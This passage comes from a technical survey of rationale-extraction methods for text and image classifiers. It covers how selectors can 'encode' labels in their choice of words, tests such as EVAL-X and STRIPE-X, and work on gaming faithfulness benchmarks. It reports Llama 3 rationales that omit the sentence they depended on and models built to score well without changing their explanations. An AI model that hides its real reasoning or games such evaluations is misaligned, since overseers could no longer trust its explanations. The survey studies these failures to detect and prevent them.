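To test this, they used three artificial datasets similar to those used to test L2X and INVASE. Each has eleven features, and the sign of the eleventh determines which of the others affect the label. The jointly trained methods selected this feature in only 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the method and dataset, but according to the lemma they should never select it. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete training and, for L2X, to a limit that sometimes left room for an extra feature. Trained models can therefore fall short of the optimum, and in this case that improved their explanations.

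### Testing selections with random masks

EVAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' test for encoding, trains a new predictor to predict the label from randomly masked inputs instead of the selector's masked inputs. The random masks keep each feature with a probability of 0.5, regardless of the input, so they carry no information about the label and the predictor has to learn from the values of the visible features. After training, it receives the features that the selector chose. If it is much less accurate than the original predictor, the original predictor probably relied on a code in the selector's masks.

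An older test, ROAR, trains a new network on inputs masked according to the explanations, so the network can learn the code too.

REAL-X is a select-then-predict method based on the same idea. Its predictor learns only from random masks, while the selector learns to choose features from which this predictor can identify the label. The predictor never adapts to the selector, so the two can't develop a code together. For comparison, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which uses the same gradient method and penalty but trains the two networks jointly. The results on MNIST were:

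| Method | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

BASE-X and REAL-X differ only in how the predictor is trained, so the comparison between them is the most informative. BASE-X selected few or no pixels for some images of the digits 1 and 7, so even an empty mask had become a signal to the predictor. On the three datasets with eleven features, REAL-X always selected the control flow feature.

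Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best, BASE-X, had 2.29. These rankings suggest that REAL-X's selections are plausible, while the EVAL-X scores come closer to testing whether the selected features contain the evidence.

EVAL-X scores may be less reliable for very small selections. A random mask keeps about 392 of the 784 pixels, so the evaluating network almost never receives an image with only one pixel visible during training. Its low accuracy on such images may be partly due to their unfamiliarity. This hardly matters for L2X, since one background pixel couldn't identify a digit anyway, but it could matter for a rationale of ten words from a long review. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against 2,048 separately trained networks,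 one for each possible selection from eleven features. The scores nearly matched, but with so few features, every selection occurs often in training.

### A definition of encoding

These examples had no common definition until Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, proposed one. A selection encodes if the fact that the selector chose those particular positions gives information about the label beyond what the words there give:

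P(label | selected words, selector chose them) ≠ P(label | selected words)

The inequality has to hold for selections that occur with nonzero probability. In Zheng and colleagues' example, suppose the classifier labels 70% of all reviews that begin with "A lovely" as positive, but none of the reviews for which the selector keeps exactly "A lovely". The selection encodes because knowing that the selector kept only these words reveals a negative label, even though the words themselves suggest a positive one.

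The definition also covers the dominant selector, since "disappointed" indicates a negative review more strongly when the selector has kept it. It covers missing control flow features for the same reason. A selector that always keeps the first two words doesn't encode, because its choice never varies. Its rationales would usually be useless, so avoiding encoding isn't enough for a good explanation. But readers could at least trust that any evidence about the label was in the words themselves.

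Puli and colleagues use the definition to evaluate EVAL-X. They prove that a selection with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. However, an encoding selection can still score higher than one that doesn't, as a small example of theirs shows. Let a, b and c be three independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label equals a with a probability of 0.9. If c is 0, it equals b with a probability of 0.9. The EVAL-X score is the average logarithm of the probability that the correct label gets from the selected values alone, so a score closer to 0 is better:

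| Selected features | EVAL-X score | Encodes? |
|---|---|---|
| c, and a or b as c determines | −0.33 | No |
| Only a or b, as c determines | −0.44 | Yes |
| Always a | −0.61 | No |
| Always c | −0.69 | No |

In the second row, a jointly trained predictor is right 90% of the time because the selection of a reveals that c is 1. A predictor that receives only the value of a can give its prediction a probability of only 70%, because a is irrelevant half the time. EVAL-X uses this lower probability, so the score is below the best. But if the selector may keep only one feature, the encoding selection has the highest score.

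This is a problem for REAL-X, whose selector learns from a predictor of the same type. Rationale methods always limit the length of the selection, and under a tight limit REAL-X can learn to encode. Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature in simulated data similar to the coin example, and at least 80% of its selections matched the encoding pattern. They also built images in which the colour of one patch determined whether the label came from the upper or the lower of two pictures of cats and dogs. When REAL-X could select only one patch, its selections matched the encoding pattern on the whole dataset. The random masks prevent the predictor from learning a code, but the selector can still base its choice of a feature on other features that it leaves out of the selection.

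Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, is the EVAL-X score minus a penalty proportional to the mutual information between the selection and the label, given the selected values. The penalty is zero only if the selection doesn't encode. With a large enough weight on the penalty, every encoding selection scores below every non-encoding one. In practice, networks have to estimate these quantities, and the estimates can be wrong.

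One test of STRIPE-X used rationales from the language model Llama 3 for short reviews. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, and some ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The prompt asked for every word the selection depended on, but for over 70% of the reviews the model gave the adjective that described the film and left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was. The rationales scored −2.78, while a selection that doesn't encode can't score below −0.69 on this task.

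Encoding may be harder to detect in ordinary text than in images. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) constructed encoded explanations for film reviews using only the classifier's predicted labels. They counted an explanation as detected if EVAL-X's accuracy was more than 10% below the usual accuracy. With selections of 10 to 100 tokens, EVAL-X detected neither of their two methods, and its accuracy rose with longer selections until it matched the usual 92.5%. A review usually contains words that fit either label, so a selector that already has the label can pick words that would lead any predictor to that label.

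### Do trained text models encode?

In select-then-predict models, unselected words still can't change the predictor's output for a fixed mask, a guarantee that attention weights don't provide. Also, a proof that the best solution encodes the answer in the choice of words doesn't show that gradient descent finds that solution. When Lei and colleagues trained a selector on smell ratings, it took nearly all its words from sentences about smell. A selector using an arbitrary code would have had no reason to favor those sentences.

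The clearest cases of encoding in trained models come from unusual conditions. L2X could keep only one pixel, so it could be accurate only by encoding the answer. Yu and colleagues' introspective selector received a predicted label as input. In the same experiment, the words that Lei and colleagues' selector left out were less useful than those a random selection left out (74.6% against 83.1%), so the words it kept contained evidence.

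In another experiment, again with passages about a beer's appearance, Yu and colleagues did find signs of degeneration in Lei and colleagues' model. Its accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for the full text and 80.4% for Yu and colleagues' full method. The model tended to select colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of these passages start with the beer's colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal positive labels and others to signal negative ones. But colour may also affect how people rate a beer's appearance, so these selections alone don't prove that the model used a code.

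Jacovi and Goldberg tested for codes directly by training a separate network to predict a model's decisions from its masks, without any of the words. They also included a model by Jain and colleagues whose selector and predictor train separately. The table shows how often the network was right:

| Dataset | Random guessing | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
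| Film sentences, two labels | 50.0% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| News topics | 25.0% | 41.4% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0% | 69.1% | – | 54.2% |
| Medical evidence | 33.3% | 33.5% | – | 38.9% |

On the first three datasets, the masks of the jointly trained models reveal more about the decision, which fits the idea that joint training encourages codes. In a related test, Jacovi and Goldberg predicted a model's decision using only the length of the selected text and its counts of capital letters and certain punctuation marks and symbols. For news topics, these predictions matched the decisions of the two jointly trained models 47% to 48% of the time, compared with 41% when the same counts came from the full text.

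They say this doesn't prove the predictors used these signals. A mask can also be related to the label when the selector is only picking out relevant words. For example, if negative reviews tend to put their complaints at the end, a selector that finds complaints will open more gates there. And if 69% is the most that another network can recover from the masks, the models could not have got their accuracy from the masks alone. The results therefore show that the masks of trained text models contain information about the label, but not how much the predictors depend on it.

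### Predict, select, verify

Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order of the steps so that the selector can't influence the decision:

1. The predictor labels the full text.
2. The selector chooses words that should lead the predictor to the same label.
3. The program gives only these words to the predictor and checks that the label stays the same.

In predict-select-verify, the model predicts a label from the full text, selects words to explain it, and then checks that those words support the label. Because the label comes from the full text, the explanation can't reduce accuracy, whereas select-then-predict models usually make more errors than full-text classifiers. The selector also can't pass the answer to the predictor, which has already chosen a label. The check guarantees that the selected words support the decision, but not that they include everything the predictor used.

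Many different selections can pass the check, so Jacovi and Goldberg look for words that explain why the predictor chose one label rather than a particular alternative. They also train the predictor on some randomly masked texts to prepare it for incomplete inputs. Zheng and colleagues still object that the predictor may respond arbitrarily to sentences with missing words. They prefer a selector that gathers evidence for every label without bias before the predictor chooses one, although they acknowledge that confirming this would require understanding the selector.

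The guarantee is limited, as the film review about Iran shows. If the predictor labels the full review negative because of "Iran", but also gives "negative" when it receives only "disappointed", then "disappointed" passes the check. That word does support the label, but the reader doesn't learn that the predictor relied on "Iran" when it read the full review.

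## 2020–2025: measuring faithfulness, and selecting words without joint training

If a mask reveals the label, the selector could be passing on the answer, but this doesn't measure how much a prediction depends on the selected words. Removing words and running the classifier again tests that more directly, and has become a common way to score rationales. Around the time these scores appeared, Jain and colleagues proposed dropping joint training so that the selector never adapts to the predictor.

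### Two subtractions

DeYoung and colleagues defined two such scores for ERASER, which combines seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Let m(x) be the probability that a classifier gives its predicted label from the full text. Let m(r) be the probability it gives the same label from the rationale alone, and m(x \ r) the probability from the text without the rationale. The scores are

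sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for the whole beer review, 0.90 for "taste is flat and stale" alone and 0.30 for the remaining words. The sufficiency score is the drop from 0.95 to 0.90, which is 0.05, and the comprehensiveness score is the drop from 0.95 to 0.30, which is 0.65. A good rationale has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. Both scores can be negative. If the remaining words gave 0.97, comprehensiveness would be −0.02, meaning the classifier was more confident without the selected words.

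Attention and LIME rank words instead of selecting them, so DeYoung and colleagues cut each ranking at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and average the scores. They also score a random ranking for comparison. The table shows the results for one classifier on film reviews. Agreement with people is high if the words that people marked are near the top of a method's ranking.

| Ranking method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap |
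|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Of the three real methods, attention agrees best with people but has the lowest comprehensiveness, while LIME agrees least and has the highest. Choosing a method by how well it matches human highlights on these reviews would therefore select the one whose words matter least to the classifier when removed.

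For models that select words outright, ERASER measures how much the selection overlaps with the human markings. If an annotator marks "flat and stale" and the model selects "taste is flat and stale", the two spans share three of the five tokens they cover together. The overlap is 0.6, which counts as a match because it is above the threshold of 0.5. Like precision on the beer reviews, overlap measures plausibility.

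DeYoung and colleagues reported only overlap for select-then-predict models, which they regard as "inherently faithful", so their faithfulness scores leave out the models in which encoding is the main worry. The sufficiency gap wouldn't have detected encoding anyway. These models predict from the rationale alone, so m(x) and m(r) are the same number and the gap is 0 for every mask, including one that keeps "A lovely" as a code for "negative". Comprehensiveness can look good too, since removing the coded words removes the signal that the predictor learned to use. Running the predictor on the full text would give a different m(x), but the predictor never received full texts in training.

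### Texts with holes in them

An ordinary classifier has the opposite problem, because it learned from complete texts but faithfulness scores depend on its output for incomplete ones. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this with a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To measure how much a word matters, it is replaced with a placeholder token. Every word is replaced with the same token, which the classifier never saw in its sentiment training, so its output for that token depends largely on the network's starting weights and training settings.

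If the classifier gives "stale" a 0.95 probability of being negative and gives the placeholder 0.30, the comprehensiveness of "stale" is 0.65. A classifier from another training run might give the placeholder 0.80, and the comprehensiveness would then be 0.15, although both classifiers treat every real word alike.

The researchers who introduced ROAR had earlier objected that when performance drops, nobody can tell whether the cause is the missing information or the strangeness of the input. Hase and colleagues don't find this convincing for a single trained classifier, because the change in words clearly caused the change in output. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from data, and a score that depends on the random seed doesn't.

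Their remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete texts too. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Unlike EVAL-X, which trains a separate network for evaluation, the method tests the same classifier that makes the predictions. But it has to be part of training, so it can't be used on a classifier that someone else has already trained.

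*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows how badly unfamiliar inputs can distort the scores. Hsia and colleagues greatly raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations for ordinary test texts. This is possible because full texts, rationales and leftovers tend to look different from one another, so a model can treat each type differently. In the extreme case, a model that outputs 0.95 for a full text could also output 0.95 for anything that looks like a rationale and 0 for anything that looks like a leftover. Any rationale would then have a sufficiency gap of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.95.

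Researchers can also raise the scores openly, by training on them. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) adds a penalty if the label is hard to predict from the highlighted words or still easy to predict without them. In the default version, gradients can't pass through the step that keeps only the top-ranked words, so this penalty changes only the classifier, which learns to depend on whatever the selector highlights. This is a legitimate way to make an explanation more accurate, though it changes the model being explained.

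Chan and colleagues report an average advantage of 32.9% over the strongest earlier methods on a combined score for faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy. The faithfulness part consists of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which the training also optimised, so it is weaker evidence than a test the model hadn't trained for.

### FRESH: score, cut, retrain

Jain and colleagues call their method FRESH. It needs no random gates and no length penalty:

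1. Train a BERT classifier on full texts and their labels.
2. Use this classifier to score every token. One version takes the attention weights from its second-to-last layer. Another uses gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change in a token's vector.
3. Keep a fixed share of each text, either the tokens with the highest scores or the unbroken span with the highest total.
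4. Train a new BERT classifier on the kept tokens alone, and use it to make the predictions.

Suppose the highest scores in the beer review are 0.30 for "stale", 0.25 for "flat", 0.12 for "lovely", 0.10 for "but" and 0.08 for "taste", while "and" scores 0.03 and "is" scores 0.02. With five tokens to keep, the new classifier receives either the five highest-scoring tokens, "lovely but taste flat stale", or the contiguous span "taste is flat and stale". The span has a lower total score, 0.68 against 0.85, but is easier to read.

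The share is the average length of human rationales for the task, rounded to the nearest 10%, or 20% where no human rationales exist. Jain and colleagues also trained a separate selector to reproduce the cuts from step 3. This didn't improve the results by itself, but it allowed them to add human highlights to the training, which helped slightly on medical articles and not at all on reading comprehension.

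The table gives macro F1 scores for the versions that keep the highest-scoring tokens. The FRESH version uses attention. Ranges show the variation across random seeds.

| Task | Words kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.59 (0.58–0.61) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.72 (0.19–0.80) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) |
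| Medical evidence | 10% | 0.73 | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) | 0.50 (0.38–0.60) | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | – | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.44 (0.30–0.55) | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) |

FRESH's clearest advantage is stability. Its scores vary by at most 0.06 between seeds, whereas those of Lei and colleagues' method vary by 0.37 on film sentences. FRESH's average score is much higher on three tasks and a point lower on the other two, although it reaches 0.66 on reading comprehension when it uses gradients instead of attention.

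The set-up put the jointly trained models at some disadvantage. These models tended to select the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues forced their selections to the required length at test time, which gave the predictors selections unlike those they had trained on. Jain and colleagues also note that zeroing word vectors may harm BERT-type networks when only the upper layers are trained, as was the case here. HardKuma's low scores are therefore partly a result of combining it with this kind of network.

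### What "by construction" guarantees

Jain and colleagues call FRESH faithful by construction because the new classifier receives only the extract. This guarantee holds even if the attention weights in step 2 explain the scoring classifier poorly, because the extract is meant to explain only the new classifier. The extract does not reliably show why the scoring classifier labelled a review negative.

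The guarantee also doesn't cover how the words are selected. The scoring classifier used the full text, so a word like "but" can determine which words the new classifier receives without appearing in the extract. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't readily show why it selected a particular rationale or how the new classifier uses it.

Separate training removes the incentive to develop a code, because the scoring classifier isn't rewarded for making the new classifier's task easier. Jacovi and Goldberg found that, on three of four datasets, FRESH's masks revealed less about its decisions than jointly trained models' masks revealed about theirs. But the new classifier trains on the finished extracts, so it can still learn any regularity in how the scoring classifier chooses words. Chan and colleagues describe select-then-predict models as a heuristic approach to faithfulness,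 since their training never optimises it.

### A prior on the selection rate

FRESH keeps the same share of every text, even if one review has a single decisive phrase and another has mixed evidence. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, kept joint training and looked for a better way to control length. Their selector mainly chooses whole sentences. It computes a probability pⱼ of keeping sentence j, and training minimises

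E[−log q(true label | kept sentences)] + β · Σ KL(pⱼ, π)

where q is the predictor's output, β is a fixed weight and π is the prior, the share of sentences that the researchers expect to matter. If people usually mark a tenth of the text, π can be 0.1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far a gate's probability is from the prior:

KL(p, π) = p · log(p / π) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − π))

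With π = 0.2, the penalty is 0 for a sentence kept with probability 0.2, 1.61 for one that is certain to be kept, and 0.22 for one that is certain to be dropped. A length penalty, by contrast, is lowest when every gate is closed, so it keeps pushing towards an empty rationale. VMASK's objective also compares gates with a prior, but that prior is 0.5, which leaves the gates of unimportant words half open.

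The objective comes from the information bottleneck, and the penalty encourages masks that don't depend on the text. A mask can convey information only by varying from text to text, so the penalty discourages encoding. It doesn't prevent it, because a single varying gate is enough to signal one of two labels.

Paranjape and colleagues trained with a Gumbel-softmax approximation because they found REINFORCE unstable. Their main comparison was with a penalty that applies only above the target length, as in Jain and colleagues' version of the 2016 method:

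| Task | Target share | Share kept, threshold penalty | Share kept, prior | F1, threshold penalty | F1, prior | F1, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 20% | 17% | 21% | 83.3 | 84.7 | 89.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 25% | 11% | 26% | 61.7 | 62.1 | 66.8 |
| Film reviews | 40% | 38% | 42% | 81.8 | 84.0 | 91.0 |
| Yes/no questions | 20% | 4% | 22% | 63.7 | 65.2 | 65.6 |
| Medical evidence | 20% | 10% | 20% | 44.7 | 46.3 | 52.1 |

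The prior brings the average close to the target on every task and still lets individual texts differ. The threshold penalty allows anything below the target, so a model that keeps 4% satisfies it but is of little use to someone who wanted 20%. The comparison doesn't include Bastings and colleagues' adjustable penalty, which serves the same purpose. The accuracy gains are small, and four of the five models are still much less accurate than their full-text counterparts. Adding human rationales for a quarter of the training texts nearly closed the gap for fact checking and reading comprehension, but not for film reviews or medical evidence.

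In some of the mistakes, the rationale looks relevant but still leads to the wrong label. Given the claim "Unforced labor is a reason for human trafficking", the model kept a passage about forced labour and labelled the claim as supported.

### Reviews from somewhere else

All these results come from test texts similar to the training texts. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained classifiers on one set of reviews and tested them on others, for example training on restaurant reviews and testing on film reviews. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness often improved, although they had expected explanations to become less faithful.

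They used Carton, Rathore and Tan's 2020 versions of the scores, which account for the classifier's output for a blank input. In these versions, higher is better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If blanking a beer review lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.20, the drop is 0.75. Keeping only the rationale lowers the probability by 0.05, so normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.05/0.75, or 0.93. Removing the rationale lowers it by 0.65, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.65/0.75, or 0.87.

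For a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, the best ranking method, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, had a sufficiency of 0.32 on other Yelp reviews and 0.45 on film sentences. But the sufficiency of randomly chosen words also rose, from 0.23 to 0.41, so the method's lead over them fell from 0.09 to 0.04. In another test, random words scored 0.27 for comprehensiveness, higher than two of the five ranking methods did. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method on unfamiliar texts only if it beats random selection.

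They also tested the predictions of HardKuma and FRESH. HardKuma used a small recurrent network, because BERT didn't improve it, so each method has its own full-text comparison. These are four of the twelve combinations, with macro F1 scores out of 100 and FRESH using the attention-times-gradient ranking:

| Trained on → tested on | Recurrent network, full text | HardKuma | BERT, full text | FRESH |
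|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences → Yelp | 68.7 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Film reviews → Yelp | 41.0 | 47.2 | 91.0 | 87.8 |
| Yelp → film sentences | 80.4 | 72.4 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Yelp → film reviews | 84.5 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 78.0 |

HardKuma's score did not differ significantly from the full-text score in nine of the twelve combinations, compared with five for FRESH. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that both can work outside their training domain, though for FRESH this depends heavily on the ranking method. The count makes HardKuma look better than it is, because in the second row it matches a full-text network that does worse than guessing, and because with only five runs per model, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance. FRESH had the higher score in eleven of the twelve combinations, partly because it used the stronger network.

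HardKuma's selection rate also depended on its training data. It kept 57% of each film sentence when trained on film sentences, but 14% when trained on Yelp. A target rate chosen for one kind of text may therefore produce much longer or shorter rationales on another.

Finally, they checked whether the ranking methods with the best faithfulness scores gave FRESH the most useful extracts. The two orderings of the methods were significantly correlated in only four cases, so words whose removal changes one classifier's output aren't necessarily the best words for training another. For the classifier trained on Yelp and tested on film sentences, the correlation was −0.67, though not significant.

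### Are shorter rationales easier to use?

Most of these methods are built on the assumption that shorter rationales are better for readers. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested this with LimitedInk, a selector that can extract a rationale of any chosen length. The researchers extracted between 10 and 50% of the words from 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly. For comparison, they chose random words at the same lengths, favouring unbroken phrases as LimitedInk does. 110 crowd workers guessed the sentiment from the selected words alone, and no worker saw the same review twice.

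When rationales were 10% of the text, people were right 61% of the time with the words LimitedInk selected and 63% with random words. With longer rationales, people did better with LimitedInk's words than with random ones, and the gains levelled off at around 40% of the text. For negative reviews at that length, the F1 score of people's guesses was 0.80 with selected words and 0.70 with random ones. The two-point difference at 10% is best treated as a tie, because the significance test that Shen and colleagues report concerns how people divided their answers between positive and negative, not how often they were right.

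Other studies suggest that the result depends on the selector. With L2X, people usually agreed with the classifier after reading only ten words, about 4% of an average film review. L2X picks isolated words, which can all express strong opinions, whereas LimitedInk favours continuous phrases. Shen and colleagues tested one selector, their own, on one dataset, so their study shows only that a short rationale can be useless to readers.

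Jain and colleagues' user study also shows why such a test should include random words. People shown one unbroken span containing 30% of a film review identified the sentiment 92% of the time when FRESH chose the span, 88% when Lei and colleagues' model chose it, and 84% when it was chosen at random. The 92% would look like strong evidence of good selection without the random span for comparison.

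### Sufficiency without the rationale's strength

In November 2025, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens asked in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* what the sufficiency gap shows about a rationale. They computed the gap for human highlights on six datasets, using four language models of similar size. If a small gap means that the highlights contain strong evidence, a model should easily recognise the highlighted words and benefit from being trained to attend to them.

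Neither prediction held. How well a model learned to recognise highlighted words was unrelated to the gap. Training attention to match the highlights improved the average score in six to eight of fourteen task versions, depending on the model, and the gap didn't reliably predict which ones. For BERT, the most promising case, a smaller gap went with a larger benefit, but the correlation of −0.49 came from six data points and wasn't significant (p = 0.33). Training with the highlights did raise BERT's F1 by 14% when detecting arguments on unfamiliar topics, compared with 1% on familiar ones.

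For individual texts, the results often contradicted expectations. On the unfamiliar topics, the accuracy of the BERT model trained with highlights was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the largest gaps than on the tenth with the smallest. ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, showed almost no difference on one task and a small difference in the opposite direction on another. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the gap measures how the surrounding words affect the prediction, and propose calling it "contextual impact".

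Part of the pattern follows from the formula. Kamp and colleagues compute the gap for the true label, so a gap of 0.6 requires the classifier to give that label a probability of at least 0.6 on the full text, which makes the prediction right. A gap of −0.6 requires a probability of at most 0.4, which makes the prediction wrong when there are two labels. Large gaps will therefore tend to go with correct predictions whatever the quality of the highlights.

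People chose the highlights in this study, so it doesn't directly test whether a small gap identifies the words a model used. But the gap is hard to interpret by itself. For the same highlights, BERT had mostly positive gaps and ModernBERT mostly negative ones, so the gap depends on the model as well as on the words. Rationales with equal gaps can also differ in how strongly they support the label. If the label's probability drops from 0.95 to 0.90, the rationale supports the label almost as strongly as the full text does. If it drops from 0.55 to 0.50 and there are only two labels, the rationale favours neither.

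## 2020–2025: changes to the training objective

Unlike FRESH, most later methods keep joint training and change its loss or its data, as Yu and colleagues had done with their adversary. They usually compare themselves with an updated form of Lei and colleagues' method, which uses Gumbel-softmax gates instead of REINFORCE and sets a target share s for the length:

loss = −log g(true label | kept words) + λ₁ · |share kept − s| + λ₂ · (switches)

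Here g is the predictor's output. The absolute value penalises selections that are too short as well as those that are too long.

Researchers mostly test these methods on Lei and colleagues' decorrelated beer reviews and on HotelReview, which Wang, Lu and Zhai presented in 2010. HotelReview has star ratings for location, service and cleanliness, which later researchers turned into positive and negative labels. The training sets range from about 14,500 reviews for location to 150,000 for cleanliness. Each aspect also has about 200 reviews with human rationales, which cover 8.5% to 11.5% of the words.

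The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of human-marked words that the model selected. F1 depends on how many words the model selects, so scores at different selection rates are hard to compare. For example, annotators marked 18.5% of the words as describing a beer's appearance, so a model that selects 10% has a recall of at most 54% and an F1 of at most 70%.

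### Using the full text as a reference

In 2021, Yu, Zhang and colleagues proposed A2R to address a problem they called interlocking. For example, early in training, the selector may happen to keep a dash in many negative reviews, and the predictor learns that a dash means "negative". If the selector then keeps "flat and stale" instead, the loss rises because the predictor hasn't learned those words, so training pushes the selector back to the dash.

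A2R adds a second predictor that receives the whole text, with each word weighted by an attention score from the selector. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, give the two losses for their own version of A2R:

attention loss = −log g_a(true label) + λ · JSD(g_a, g_r)

rationale loss = −log g_r(true label) + λ · JSD(g_a, g_r)

Here g_a is the output based on the weighted text, g_r is the output based on the kept words, and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them. Because the weights are never exactly zero, the selector also gets a gradient for words it would otherwise have dropped.

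Both of A2R's predictors learn alongside the selector, so both can pick up the same accidental pattern. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, avoid this with DAR, which first trains a predictor on full texts and then freezes it. The selector has to choose words from which both the frozen predictor and the ordinary one can identify the label:

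loss = −log g(true label | kept words) − log g_full(true label | kept words) + length and switch penalties

The frozen predictor has never learned to associate a dash with the label "negative". If it gives that label a probability of 0.5 from the dash and 0.9 from "flat and stale", its part of the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.11 when the selector switches from the dash to the phrase.

To motivate DAR, Liu and colleagues gave full hotel reviews to predictors trained with the original method. The service predictor recognised 1% of the positive reviews and the cleanliness predictor recognised none, although both did well on the selected words. This could be a sign of a code, but these predictors had never received a full review in training, so unfamiliar input may explain part of the failure. DAR's frozen predictor has the reverse problem, since it was trained on full reviews but must evaluate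 fragments. DAR also doesn't rule out a dominant selector, since "disappointed" can satisfy both predictors even if the selector chose it because of "Iran".

The F1 scores were:

| Aspect | Original method | A2R | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 72.8 | 72.9 | 79.8 |
| Beer, smell | 65.9 | 70.0 | 74.4 |
| Beer, palate | 51.0 | 58.0 | 66.6 |
| Hotel, location | 48.6 | 43.1 | 56.0 |
| Hotel, service | 39.1 | 37.2 | 48.4 |
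| Hotel, cleanliness | 33.0 | 33.3 | 39.5 |

The scores aren't entirely comparable. The beer scores for the first two methods come from the A2R paper, whose models select one whole sentence, while DAR selects individual words. For the hotel reviews, Liu and colleagues ran A2R themselves and reported its best test-set F1, which favours A2R.

Hu and Yu (2024), in *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability*, use a full-text module to guide the selector directly. Their method, G-RAT, computes an attention score for every word, with random noise added. It divides each score by the average score and caps the result at 1. In a review of twenty tokens the average is 0.05, so a score of 0.15 for "stale" becomes 1 and a score of 0.02 for "lovely" becomes 0.4. The extra loss is

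τ · λ_guide · (mismatch between gates and scaled scores) + (1 − τ) · λ_match · JSD(full-text output, rationale output)

where τ falls from 1 to 0 during training. At first, the selector mainly learns to imitate the scores. Later, the predictor learns to match the full-text output. Hu and Yu add the noise to make it harder for the positions of the kept words to carry the label.

### Shared encoders and unequal learning rates

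FR, from 2022, adds no further predictor. The selector and the predictor share one encoder, the part of a network that turns word vectors into vectors that reflect the context:

gates = select(Enc(full text))

prediction = classify(Enc(kept words))

Since the same encoder has to process full texts for the selector, it can't adapt only to whatever the selector happens to keep. DR, from 2023, changes only the size of the training steps:

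θ_selector ← θ_selector − η₁ · gradient

θ_predictor ← θ_predictor − η₂ · gradient, with η₂ different from η₁

If the predictor takes smaller steps, it needs longer to fit an accidental pattern, and the selector can try other words in the meantime.

Two deliberately bad starting points show what sharing an encoder can fix. In the first, the predictor trains for twenty rounds on only the first sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance, before joint training on the palate ratings begins. In the second, the selector first learns to keep the opening word for one label and drop it for the other, so it starts with a ready-made code. Hu and Yu vary the strength of this code from 55 upwards. Their results for palate were:

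| Starting point | Original: accuracy / F1 | FR: accuracy / F1 | G-RAT: accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad predictor, 20 rounds | 75.6 / 0.6 | 83.1 / 52.9 | 85.5 / 59.0 |
| Coded selector, strength 65 | 83.7 / 0.2 | 85.7 / 0.3 | 83.7 / 59.6 |
| Coded selector, strength 75 | 80.8 / 0.2 | 83.7 / 0.2 | 82.6 / 1.1 |

FR recovers from a bad predictor but not from a selector that already has a code, meaning that it signals the label through its choice of words. G-RAT recovers from a moderately strong code but fails with a stronger one. In the failures, prediction accuracy stays above 75% even though the selected words barely overlap with the human rationale, so accuracy can't be used to detect the problem.

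### Replacing selected words at random

Storek and colleagues leave the loss alone and corrupt the rationale on its way to the predictor. During training, the program replaces some of the selected words with random ones. It spares words with a high TF-IDF score, which are frequent in the text at hand but rare in other texts. The probability of replacing word w in a document d is

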